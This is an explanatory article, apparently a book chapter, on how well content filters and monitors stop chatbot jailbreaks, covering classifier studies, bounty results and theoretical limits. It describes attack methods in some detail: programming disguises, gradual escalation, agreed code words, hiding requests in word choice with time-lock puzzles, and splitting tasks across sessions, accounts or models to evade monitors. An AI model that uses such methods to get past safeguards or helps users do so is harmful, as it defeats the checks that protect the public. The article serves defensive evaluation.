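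A general model used as a judge needs no special training, and a company can change its instructions in minutes. In this test o3 missed almost nothing, but it took seven seconds and cost about one US cent per exchange, which is a lot for a product with millions of users. It also blocked more harmless prompts than Llama Guard did. Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three versions of written instructions to act as a filter against classifiers they had trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

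### How filters do against known jailbreaks

Xin and colleagues then turned to ten published attacks, which they tried on seven models. They recorded how often each filter flagged the prompt, how often it flagged the answer, and how often an exchange passed both checks. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Success without filters | Llama Guard flags prompt | Llama Guard flags answer | Passes Llama Guard | Passes o3 |
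|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model keeps rewriting the request | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% | 4% |
| Request disguised as a programming task | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Request reworded inside an invented scenario | 76% | 90% | 93% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation (Crescendo) | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

The table shows why a company would want to check both prompts and answers. Llama Guard missed most prompts that used the programming disguise, but the answers revealed the attack. Crescendo was easier to detect from the prompts, since its answers alone were seldom flagged.

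An exchange that ends in a refusal can pass both checks, so a pass does not always mean that the jailbreak succeeded. Some of the published rates also contradict each other, so small differences between results mean little. For one attack on GPT-4o, for example, PromptGuard flags 99% of prompts, yet 29% of exchanges pass.

The study's main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Xin and colleagues infer that tests of models alone may have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. That inference is sound for products that run a good filter. But the main finding is weaker than it sounds, because one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. The useful evidence therefore comes from the other five filters, mostly from o3.

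A real product doesn't run all six filters either. An attack that o3 would catch can get through if the company uses Llama Guard, which missed nearly half of the exchanges in the table's first row. A company could run several filters and block whatever any of them flags, but it would then also block every harmless prompt that any of them flags by mistake. If OpenAI's service, Llama Guard and o3 made their mistakes independently, together they would block about 23% of the study's harmless prompts. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same words tend to trigger false positives in different filters, but it could not be below 14%, the rate for o3 alone.

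Researchers had designed most of the ten attacks in the study to overcome a model's refusals rather than to evade filters, and many of the resulting prompts were openly malicious. The attacks that hid their meaning better got past some of the filters more often. Someone attacking a real product can see which attempts fail and reword them, so the results may not hold for attacks aimed at the filters themselves.

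The study also tested old models. When it appeared at a conference in July 2026, its newest model, GPT-4o, dated from 2024, and its open-weight models were small ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. This probably matters less for the input filters, which check the same prompt whichever model receives it, than for the answers. A current model may give a clear, well-encoded reply to a disguised prompt that confused a small model in 2024, just as Base64 worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

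A more recent audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), tested six defences against attacks that read like ordinary prose. People can add these defences to an open-weight model on their own computer. Some inspect the prompt, while others scramble, shorten or paraphrase it in the hope that an attack will fail when its wording changes. The audit tried 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, gathered from more than 40 public sources, on six models.

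Without any defence, the average attack success rate was 13.3%. Across the five defences against single prompts, it ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. One of the five filters prompts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It helps against attacks that append computer-generated gibberish, but these prompts read like normal English, and the filter flagged none of them in 3,000 checks. On Microsoft's Phi-4, a defence that scrambles characters raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. The audit made 30 comparisons of this kind, so a single increase of that size could be due to chance.

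The sixth defence monitored whole conversations in which the attacker spread the request over four turns. It caught 12% of the successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the conversations that had not been jailbroken, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. This result partly reflects the audit's own version of the monitor, because the published design did not specify when to raise an alarm and Pratap and colleagues had to supply a rule. The monitor's developers had reported that it stopped 93% of the attacks in their own test set.

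The audit is strong evidence against relying on how a prompt looks. It offers much less evidence about trained classifiers, and may even count in their favour. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which is also used as an output filter, to decide whether an attack had worked. Every jailbreak they counted was therefore an answer that Llama Guard had classified as harmful, and the same classifier with the same instructions could have blocked it.

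### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about filters for the most dangerous subjects, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with separate input and output classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

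That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. On a set of artificial jailbreaks, Claude alone blocked 14%, and Claude with the classifiers blocked more than 95%. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, the increase in refusals amounts to about 19, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry.

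The thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate thus come from different systems. Anthropic partly closed that gap in February 2025 with a public challenge on chemical weapons. Anthropic estimates that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants could check whether an answer was good enough with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have.

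Attackers learned to exploit filters that check inputs and outputs separately. Suppose a customer gets the bakery's chatbot to write "gravel" wherever it means ginger. An output filter that checks only the answer would not recognize "two spoons of gravel" as secret. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers still got past it by scattering the pieces of a request through harmless material.

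Cunningham and colleagues addressed this problem with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it, so that a code word like "gravel" appears beside the instruction that defines it. This needed no new training because they took an input classifier and ran it on the answer as well, a batch of tokens at a time.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the separate filters and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt but used 50% more computing power.

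A cascade further reduced the computation needed. A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which makes the decision. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage, because each one uses some extra computing time and the user never notices. The first stage also raises the base rate of harmful requests at the second. If nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a million are among the 100,000 passed on, about one in 1,000 requests reaching the larger classifier is harmful, instead of one in 10,000.

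The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity:

`p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)`

Here *ψ_t* is the long list of numbers that represents the conversation inside the model at token *t*. *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Like the refusal direction in the previous section, *W* defines one direction in the model's internal space. The model already calculates *ψ_t* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

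Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests. Each training conversation has one label, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two conversations may open with the same innocent question about yeast and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by

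`w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)`

where *z_t* is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the scored positions in the conversation, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless count for very little, so it can rate the opening correctly without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, because one alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

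When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination works better than two separate classifiers because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. By August 2026 this design was in an ordinary product, Claude Opus 5, which according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* uses a probe on every request and a second model to judge whatever the probe flags.

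Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

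The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in security is only plausible, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate they found them in the older separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

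The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older system and found that it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe each refused just under 0.04%, slightly less than the final version.

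### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible when the forbidden subject is narrow and most users never go near it. Cybersecurity and general biology are much broader, and for these Anthropic relies on its safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. It does this by setting a low score threshold for blocking, so a dangerous request disguised to look a little safer can still score above the threshold and be blocked.

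The width of the margin became a political question in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then withdrew the model for more than two weeks. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and said the technique had exposed no unique capability. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

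The biology margin changed in the opposite direction. To achieve the 85% cut in August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. Raising the old classifier's threshold would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Retraining can widen the gap between the scores of harmless and harmful requests, so the company can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones.

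It is hard to judge from outside how many harmful requests the new classifier lets through. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but published no figure for the harmful ones it misses. The 85% cut in blocking also started from a near-total block, so it mainly reflects how many people had been asking about their lab results, symptoms and homework.

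Professional biologists gained much less. The classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for drug development. As an example of the research this could hinder, Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request to do the same today would look a lot like a request for a poison.

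Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of mistaken blocks but doesn't eliminate it. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its filters on performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the questions. People who defend computer systems lose access to the better model, as attackers do.

The switch also caused trouble for independent testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change of model in a separate log, not in the answer itself. Testers had to search the logs to find out which answers credited to Fable 5 had come from Opus 4.8.

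Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its filters still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Even on Opus 5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so something in an attached document can cause the system to send a user's innocent question to a weaker model.

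## Why no content filter can be complete

A complete filter would block every forbidden text and let every permitted one through. It would have to do both, because a filter that blocks everything is useless. Filters have become more accurate, but there are four arguments that none can ever be complete. Each rests on a different fact: people can encode text, filters usually have less computing power than the models they guard, forbidden tasks have permissible parts, and a request doesn't reveal its sender's purpose. Companies can answer some of these arguments by changing their filters.

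### Meaning can be encoded

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues gave two versions of the first argument, one of which concerns programs. A company that wants to block malware has to judge a program by what it does, because the same behaviour can be coded in endlessly many ways. By Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no procedure can correctly sort all programs by what they compute, except in the trivial cases where every program passes or none does. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless.

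The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a filter that errs only by blocking too much. A company could block every program it can't verify as safe, which would stop all malware but also a great many harmless programs.

The other version covers texts of limited length and needs three premises. First, encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it permissible if the reader can decode it. For example, the bakery's secret recipe is still forbidden in cipher if the customer has the key. Second, the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes. Third, the filter checks only the answer and has no information about which codes the user knows.

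Now suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take a permitted text *a*, such as "We open at nine", and a forbidden text *b*, the recipe. Some reversible code *g* turns one into the other:

`g(b) = a`

"We open at nine" might therefore be an encoded version of the recipe, so by the first premise the filter has to forbid it. This is true of every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid either everything or nothing.

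The third premise is the weak point. The user has to tell the model which code to use, so a filter that checks the request and the answer together can detect the code being set up. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter, but reply that the description of a code may itself be a program. The first version of the argument would then apply again, because the filter may have to run the program to determine what it does.

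The proof also relies on codes that would not help an attacker. A customer who could write a rule that turns the recipe into "We open at nine" would already have the recipe. A real attacker needs a general code that works on texts he hasn't seen, and its output often looks like nonsense, which a filter can detect.

### A filter with less computing power than its model

A company runs its filter on every request, so it normally gives the filter much less computing power than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this gap can be enough to hide a request from the filter.

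Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the classic version, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and encrypts the message with the key

`r^(2^t) mod n`

Getting this key means squaring *r* *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Cryptographers believe that someone who knows only *n* has to do all *t* squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The sender, who knows *p* and *q*, can first reduce the exponent to `2^t mod (p−1)(q−1)`. If *p* is 5, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the exponent falls from 1,024 to 24. Both methods give 16, but the sender needs five multiplications instead of ten. The sender's method stays short even when a larger *t* makes the other much longer.

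For any source of varied, innocent requests, the main theorem guarantees a way of writing harmful requests, and a model that obeys them, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The proof uses the fact that an innocent request can be worded in many ways, so the choice of wording can carry a hidden message. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's key and uses the result, which looks random, to choose the words of an innocent request. The model recovers the encrypted request from the wording, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and obeys it, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

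The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter can't look inside the model while it runs. The strongest objection is that the theorem only proves that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues had to construct one that searches the wording of its prompts for hidden instructions and follows them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude behaves this way.

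They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million. This justifies caution but isn't evidence about any particular chatbot. Milder forms of the gap have already occurred, and they are better evidence. GPT-4 could read Base64 fluently when GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't, so a filter built on GPT-3.5 would have missed requests that GPT-4 could decode.

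Ball and colleagues also proved that hidden requests can get past filters with ample computing power. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the requests. This requires a model that collaborates with attackers. They also proved that when a filter rewrites prompts instead of blocking them, a hidden request survives if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, could survive the same edits.

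Their theorem on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model, they show how to build a second one that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The harmful content is again hidden behind a puzzle, this time one that would take the filter too long to solve. This matters little for ordinary jailbreaks, because a user who wanted the hidden content would also have to solve the puzzle, unless she knew the shortcut. It is closer to another danger they describe, in which an AI system writes a complex business plan whose harm is hard to recognise from the text.

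Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, add a premise about safety training. They assume that it makes harmful answers rarer without making any of them impossible:

`P_before(y | x) > 0  ⇒  P_after(y | x) > 0`

Here *x* is the request, *y* is an answer, and the two terms are the answer's probability before and after safety training. A filter that must choose an answer after a limited number of queries to the model will sometimes choose a harmful one. For one class of filters, Dutt and colleagues give a lower bound on the order of *d*/*m* for the share of harmful answers that remains, where *d* measures how complex the set of harmful answers is and *m* is the number of queries. The result depends on the filter having to pick one of the model's own answers, because a filter that could return a stock refusal could block every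 harmful answer by refusing everything.

### Harmless parts, forbidden whole

The third argument is based on decomposition, which means splitting a complex task into simpler parts, and it needs no codes or puzzles. Honest people need most of those parts for other purposes, so a useful chatbot has to supply them. A filter that checks one part at a time has no basis for blocking any of them, and the user can then put them together. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "mosaic prompts" and note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, where several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a human.

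Suppose the bakery's chatbot must not reveal the recipe for the ginger biscuits, but may answer questions about allergies, nutrition and supplies. One person opens four separate sessions:

| Who seems to be asking | Answer | What it reveals, per biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an allergy | The biscuits contain flour, butter, sugar and ginger | The list of ingredients |
| A flour merchant | A batch of 300 takes 6 kg of flour | 20 g of flour |
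| A customer on a diet | Each biscuit has 8 g of sugar and 5 g of fat | 8 g of sugar and about 6 g of butter, which is four-fifths fat |
| A spice merchant | A 1 kg tub of ginger lasts ten batches | A third of a gram of ginger |

None of the answers contains the recipe, and a chatbot that withheld them all would be of little use to the bakery's customers and suppliers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and others concluded that tests of a chatbot's safety should assess what dangerous information its answers could help a user infer, rather than whether the answers are dangerous.

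In the extreme case, the filter permits only two answers, such as yes and no. The customer can still ask whether a batch takes more than eight spoons of ginger, then narrow the range with more questions. Four answers are enough to identify one amount out of 16.

Decomposition usually isn't a jailbreak under the three conditions in the first section. No single answer serves the forbidden goal, so the Judge returns 0 every time. Checking the filter's decisions one by one would therefore reveal no mistake.

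A user can also send the parts to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but forbidden one. A capable, well-guarded model will do the hard part, and a weak open-weight model will do the forbidden part. In the bakery's case, the strong model might develop an excellent plain biscuit and the weak one might add the forbidden ginger.

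One test by Jones and colleagues asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded in about 3% of cases or fewer when used alone, and in 43% when combined. For malicious scripts the gain was smaller, from 11% for the best single model to 22% for the best combination. GPT-4 graded both tests, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be a grading error. The researchers did not bypass any safeguard of the stronger model, so even a perfect filter on that model would not have stopped them.

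The main objection to the argument is that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A chatbot that prints the alphabet has supplied the parts of every written secret, but they are only useful to someone who already knows how to arrange them. The person in the bakery example had to know what fraction of butter is fat. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this often limits the method. However, a weak model can supply some of the missing knowledge. In the test with malicious scripts, Jones and colleagues had the weak model choose which harmless tasks to send to the strong one.

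Better refusals may push attackers towards decomposition. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered 1% correctly when asked directly, at most 19% with the jailbreaks tested, and 51% with decomposition, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 benchmark, found that agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) refuse whole harmful tasks much more often than the same tasks split into parts.

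### Detecting a divided task

A company can try to recognise a divided task from its parts, but checking each request separately hardly works. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. After further training on examples of these same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

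The researchers then judged users instead of requests. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a second model read them together. With a large model as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model gained only 0.03. Mixing in many harmless requests still raised the number of false positives considerably.

It matters that the second model reads the requests together, because adding up separate scores isn't enough. The conversation monitor that missed 88% of successful jailbreaks in the audit by Pratap and colleagues kept a running total:

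`G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i)`

The score *ℓ_i* is positive if turn *i* looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total *G* crosses a threshold. This rule provably detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the scores are negative on average before the attack and positive on average once it starts. When each turn of an attack looks harmless, the scores and their total stay low.

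Monitors that read the whole conversation do much better. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of such monitors and simpler ones on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. Most caught between 78% and 96% of harmful tasks that had been split into parts, while flagging at most 10% of harmless tasks. A company could not act on every alarm at a rate near 10%; Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

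The alarms also often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The first alarm was well timed in only 14% to 50% of divided tasks, and it came too early in nearly all the others that the monitors caught. Many early alarms came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of 21 that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions usually flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step, which suggests that they were reacting partly to how the request sounded.

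In those transcripts, all the parts were in one place. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks spread over many accounts. A monitor that caught essentially every divided task within one conversation caught only about 20% of those spread over several. The paper's own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, and when a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together.

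With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% of attacks while blocking 1.5% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor that blocked the same share caught 55%. The advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and in real traffic harmful conversations may be much rarer than one in a hundred. Blocking 1.5% would also stop about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. During two months of red-teaming, the system unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same trick under different accounts.

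### The same words from a defender and a criminal

The fourth argument applies even to a filter with unlimited computing power and a complete record of the conversation. Whether it is right to help someone often depends on what that person intends to do, and two people with opposite aims can send the same words. A filter that judges only the words must treat both people alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

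Some requests made for illegal purposes look the same as ordinary ones. The man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. People applying for remote jobs under false identities have used chatbots to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants do every day.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on who sends the request. Let *s* be the share of senders who mean harm. A filter that allows the request is wrong about the share *s*, and one that blocks it is wrong about 1 − *s*, so the error is at least

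`min(s, 1 − s)`

Suppose 1,000 people use the same words to ask a chatbot to find the flaws in a login page, and ten of them are intruders. The filter must either help the ten intruders or refuse the other 990 people. A better classifier can't solve this, because all the requests are identical.

One can object that a company doesn't need to know anyone's intent. It can decide what to block by weighing the consequences, and block a request when

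`s × H > (1 − s) × B`

where *H* is the harm from helping one malicious sender and *B* the benefit of helping one honest sender. If 1% of senders mean harm, the company should block only if *H* is more than 99 times *B*. That may be true of a recipe for a nerve agent and false of a question about a login page. A filter could in principle apply this rule without error.

I think the objection is sound, but it changes what "complete" means. The filter would then enforce a policy known to turn away some honest people or help some criminals. That policy does little harm where few honest people need the answer. It does much more harm in cybersecurity and biology, where many do. Nobody knows *s* or *H* with much precision, either. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* similarly concludes that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users.

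### Which replies answer which arguments

One response is to give the filter as much computing power as the model and have it check the model's answers. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues then doesn't apply, because it assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. This also helps with encoded messages, since the filter can run any decoding program the model can. Ball and colleagues ask why a company with such a filter wouldn't use it as the chatbot, and who would check the filter. A second model still adds some protection, because an attacker has to fool both.

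Companies save money by sending only suspicious traffic to their larger classifiers, so a cheaper first stage has to flag a request before a larger one examines it. This brings back the gap between filter and model, because the first stage can miss a disguised request that the model understands. Ball and colleagues' results concern filters outside the model, so they don't cover Anthropic's probes, which read the model's own activity. A probe may detect what the model has decoded from a disguised request, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

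Another reply is to refuse any text that the filter can't read. This answers the practical form of the encoding argument, but it also blocks legitimate text from programmers who work with encoded data and people who write in languages the filter handles badly. It doesn't stop codes that look like ordinary prose, such as writing "gravel" to mean ginger. Glukhov and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which the company approves every possible input and output in advance, turning the chatbot into a large lookup table.

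The natural way to counter decomposition is to judge whole conversations and accounts. This also exposes a code that a user sets up in one message and uses in the next. It helps a little with judging intent, because a pattern of requests reveals more about a person than a single request does, and identity checks can add facts that aren't in the text. But a company can't see the parts of a task that a user sends to a competitor or to an open-weight model on her own computer.

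### What a proof of impossibility leaves open

A proof that no filter is complete does not show how often a filter fails. It applies equally to a filter that misses half of all harmful requests and one that misses one in a billion. Rice's theorem also applies to antivirus software, but people still install it because it only has to recognise the malware that criminals actually write.

Dutt and colleagues tried to connect the theory to measured failure rates. They used simple filters to select from a growing number of a model's answers to adversarial prompts. With the best of the three basic filters, the share of harmful answers from a small Llama model fell from 42% with one answer to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The researchers interpret the levelling off as a "harm floor" that more filtering cannot remove.

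The figures are weak evidence for such a floor. The larger model's rate still fell by a quarter at the last step, and the theoretical limit *d*/*m* approaches zero as the number of queries grows. The filters mostly scored answers by keywords, and keywords also decided which answers counted as harmful. Better filters might have left far fewer harmful answers, and human judges might have classified the answers differently.

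A low failure rate on ordinary traffic wouldn't show that a filter is secure either, because attackers search for the requests it misses. The proofs imply that, under their assumptions, such requests always exist. The protection a filter gives therefore depends on how long the search takes and how much it costs.

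## How much effort a jailbreak takes

A jailbreak takes time and money, and sometimes gets the user's account banned. No company can make jailbreaks impossible, but it can make them hard enough that most people give up. How hard they need to be depends on the subject, since someone seeking a weapon will persist longer than someone who wants a rude poem.

### Trying again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time, and the user can also reword it. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

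`1 − (1 − p)^n`

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against a patient user. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bans make a large difference. Suppose each failed try carries a 5% chance, *b*, of losing the account. The chance that the user succeeds before the company bans her is

`p / (p + (1 − p) × b) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17`

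She can open another account, of course. On average she will need 100 tries and lose about five accounts before she succeeds. If a try costs *c* and a replacement account costs *a*, her expected cost is

`(c + (1 − p) × b × a) / p`

At 10 cents a try and $20 an account, that comes to $109, $99 of it for accounts. Either halving the success rate or doubling the price of an account, for example by checking identities, would roughly double her cost.

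Real success rates are similar. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The last two columns below apply the formulas to two models released in November 2026, keeping the invented 5% ban rate.

| Model and subject | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Success before a ban |
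|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 95% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | over 99% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | over 99% | 57% |

These calculations assume that tries are independent, but tries are seldom independent in practice. An average success rate of 1% could mean a 2% chance on half of all requests and no chance on the rest. Someone who picked a request at random and tried it 100 times would then succeed 43% of the time, not the 63% calculated by assuming independence. A prompt that an input filter always blocks will fail no matter how often the user sends it.

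The effort also depends on who is attempting the jailbreak. Gray Swan reports public red-teaming of 26 models in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. The gap is probably due partly to participants who gave up after a few messages and partly to differences in skill.

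The attacker and the company both learn from failed attempts. An attacker who sees which wordings fail can choose better ones, which raises *p*. The company sees the same failures, and repeated flags on one account make a ban more likely. If the company also groups similar requests from different accounts, the attacker can't escape earlier flags by opening a new account.

### Letting a program do the trying

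In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a program could search for jailbreaks automatically. The program added a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request and altered the suffix piece by piece, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It chose those changes using the model's internal calculations, so it had to run on open-weight models. But some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. Most suffixes looked like gibberish, so a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, can catch them.

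Later programs had one language model write the prompts for another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model revises the prompt. This method produces readable prompts and needs only the access that any customer has. In a study published in 2026, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave reasoning models initial instructions, then let them plan and conduct whole conversations with their targets without human help.

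Defenders use the same kind of tool. The networking company Cisco plans to add one of Anthropic's most capable models to its product for testing AI systems, according to *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026). In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

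Automation reduces the effort each try takes, so more of the attacker's effort goes into replacing accounts. It also makes a fixed list of old jailbreaks a poor test of a new defence. Suppose the bakery collects 1,000 messages that once got its chatbot to reveal the biscuit recipe and trains a filter to block them. The filter would block almost all of those messages in a test, but the result would be little evidence that it could stop a customer, or a program, that notices which messages are blocked and rewrites them. A fair test has to let the attackers study the defence and adapt to it.

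*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) cites a study in which Ren and colleagues compared many safety benchmarks with measures of general ability. They found that scores against fixed attacks tended to rise as models became more capable, but scores against attacks that change in response to the model were relatively weakly related to ability. A company could therefore report steady progress on a fixed test without having made its models much harder to jailbreak.

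### Hours of expert work

AISI measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must extract forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. AISI's December 2025 trends report said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

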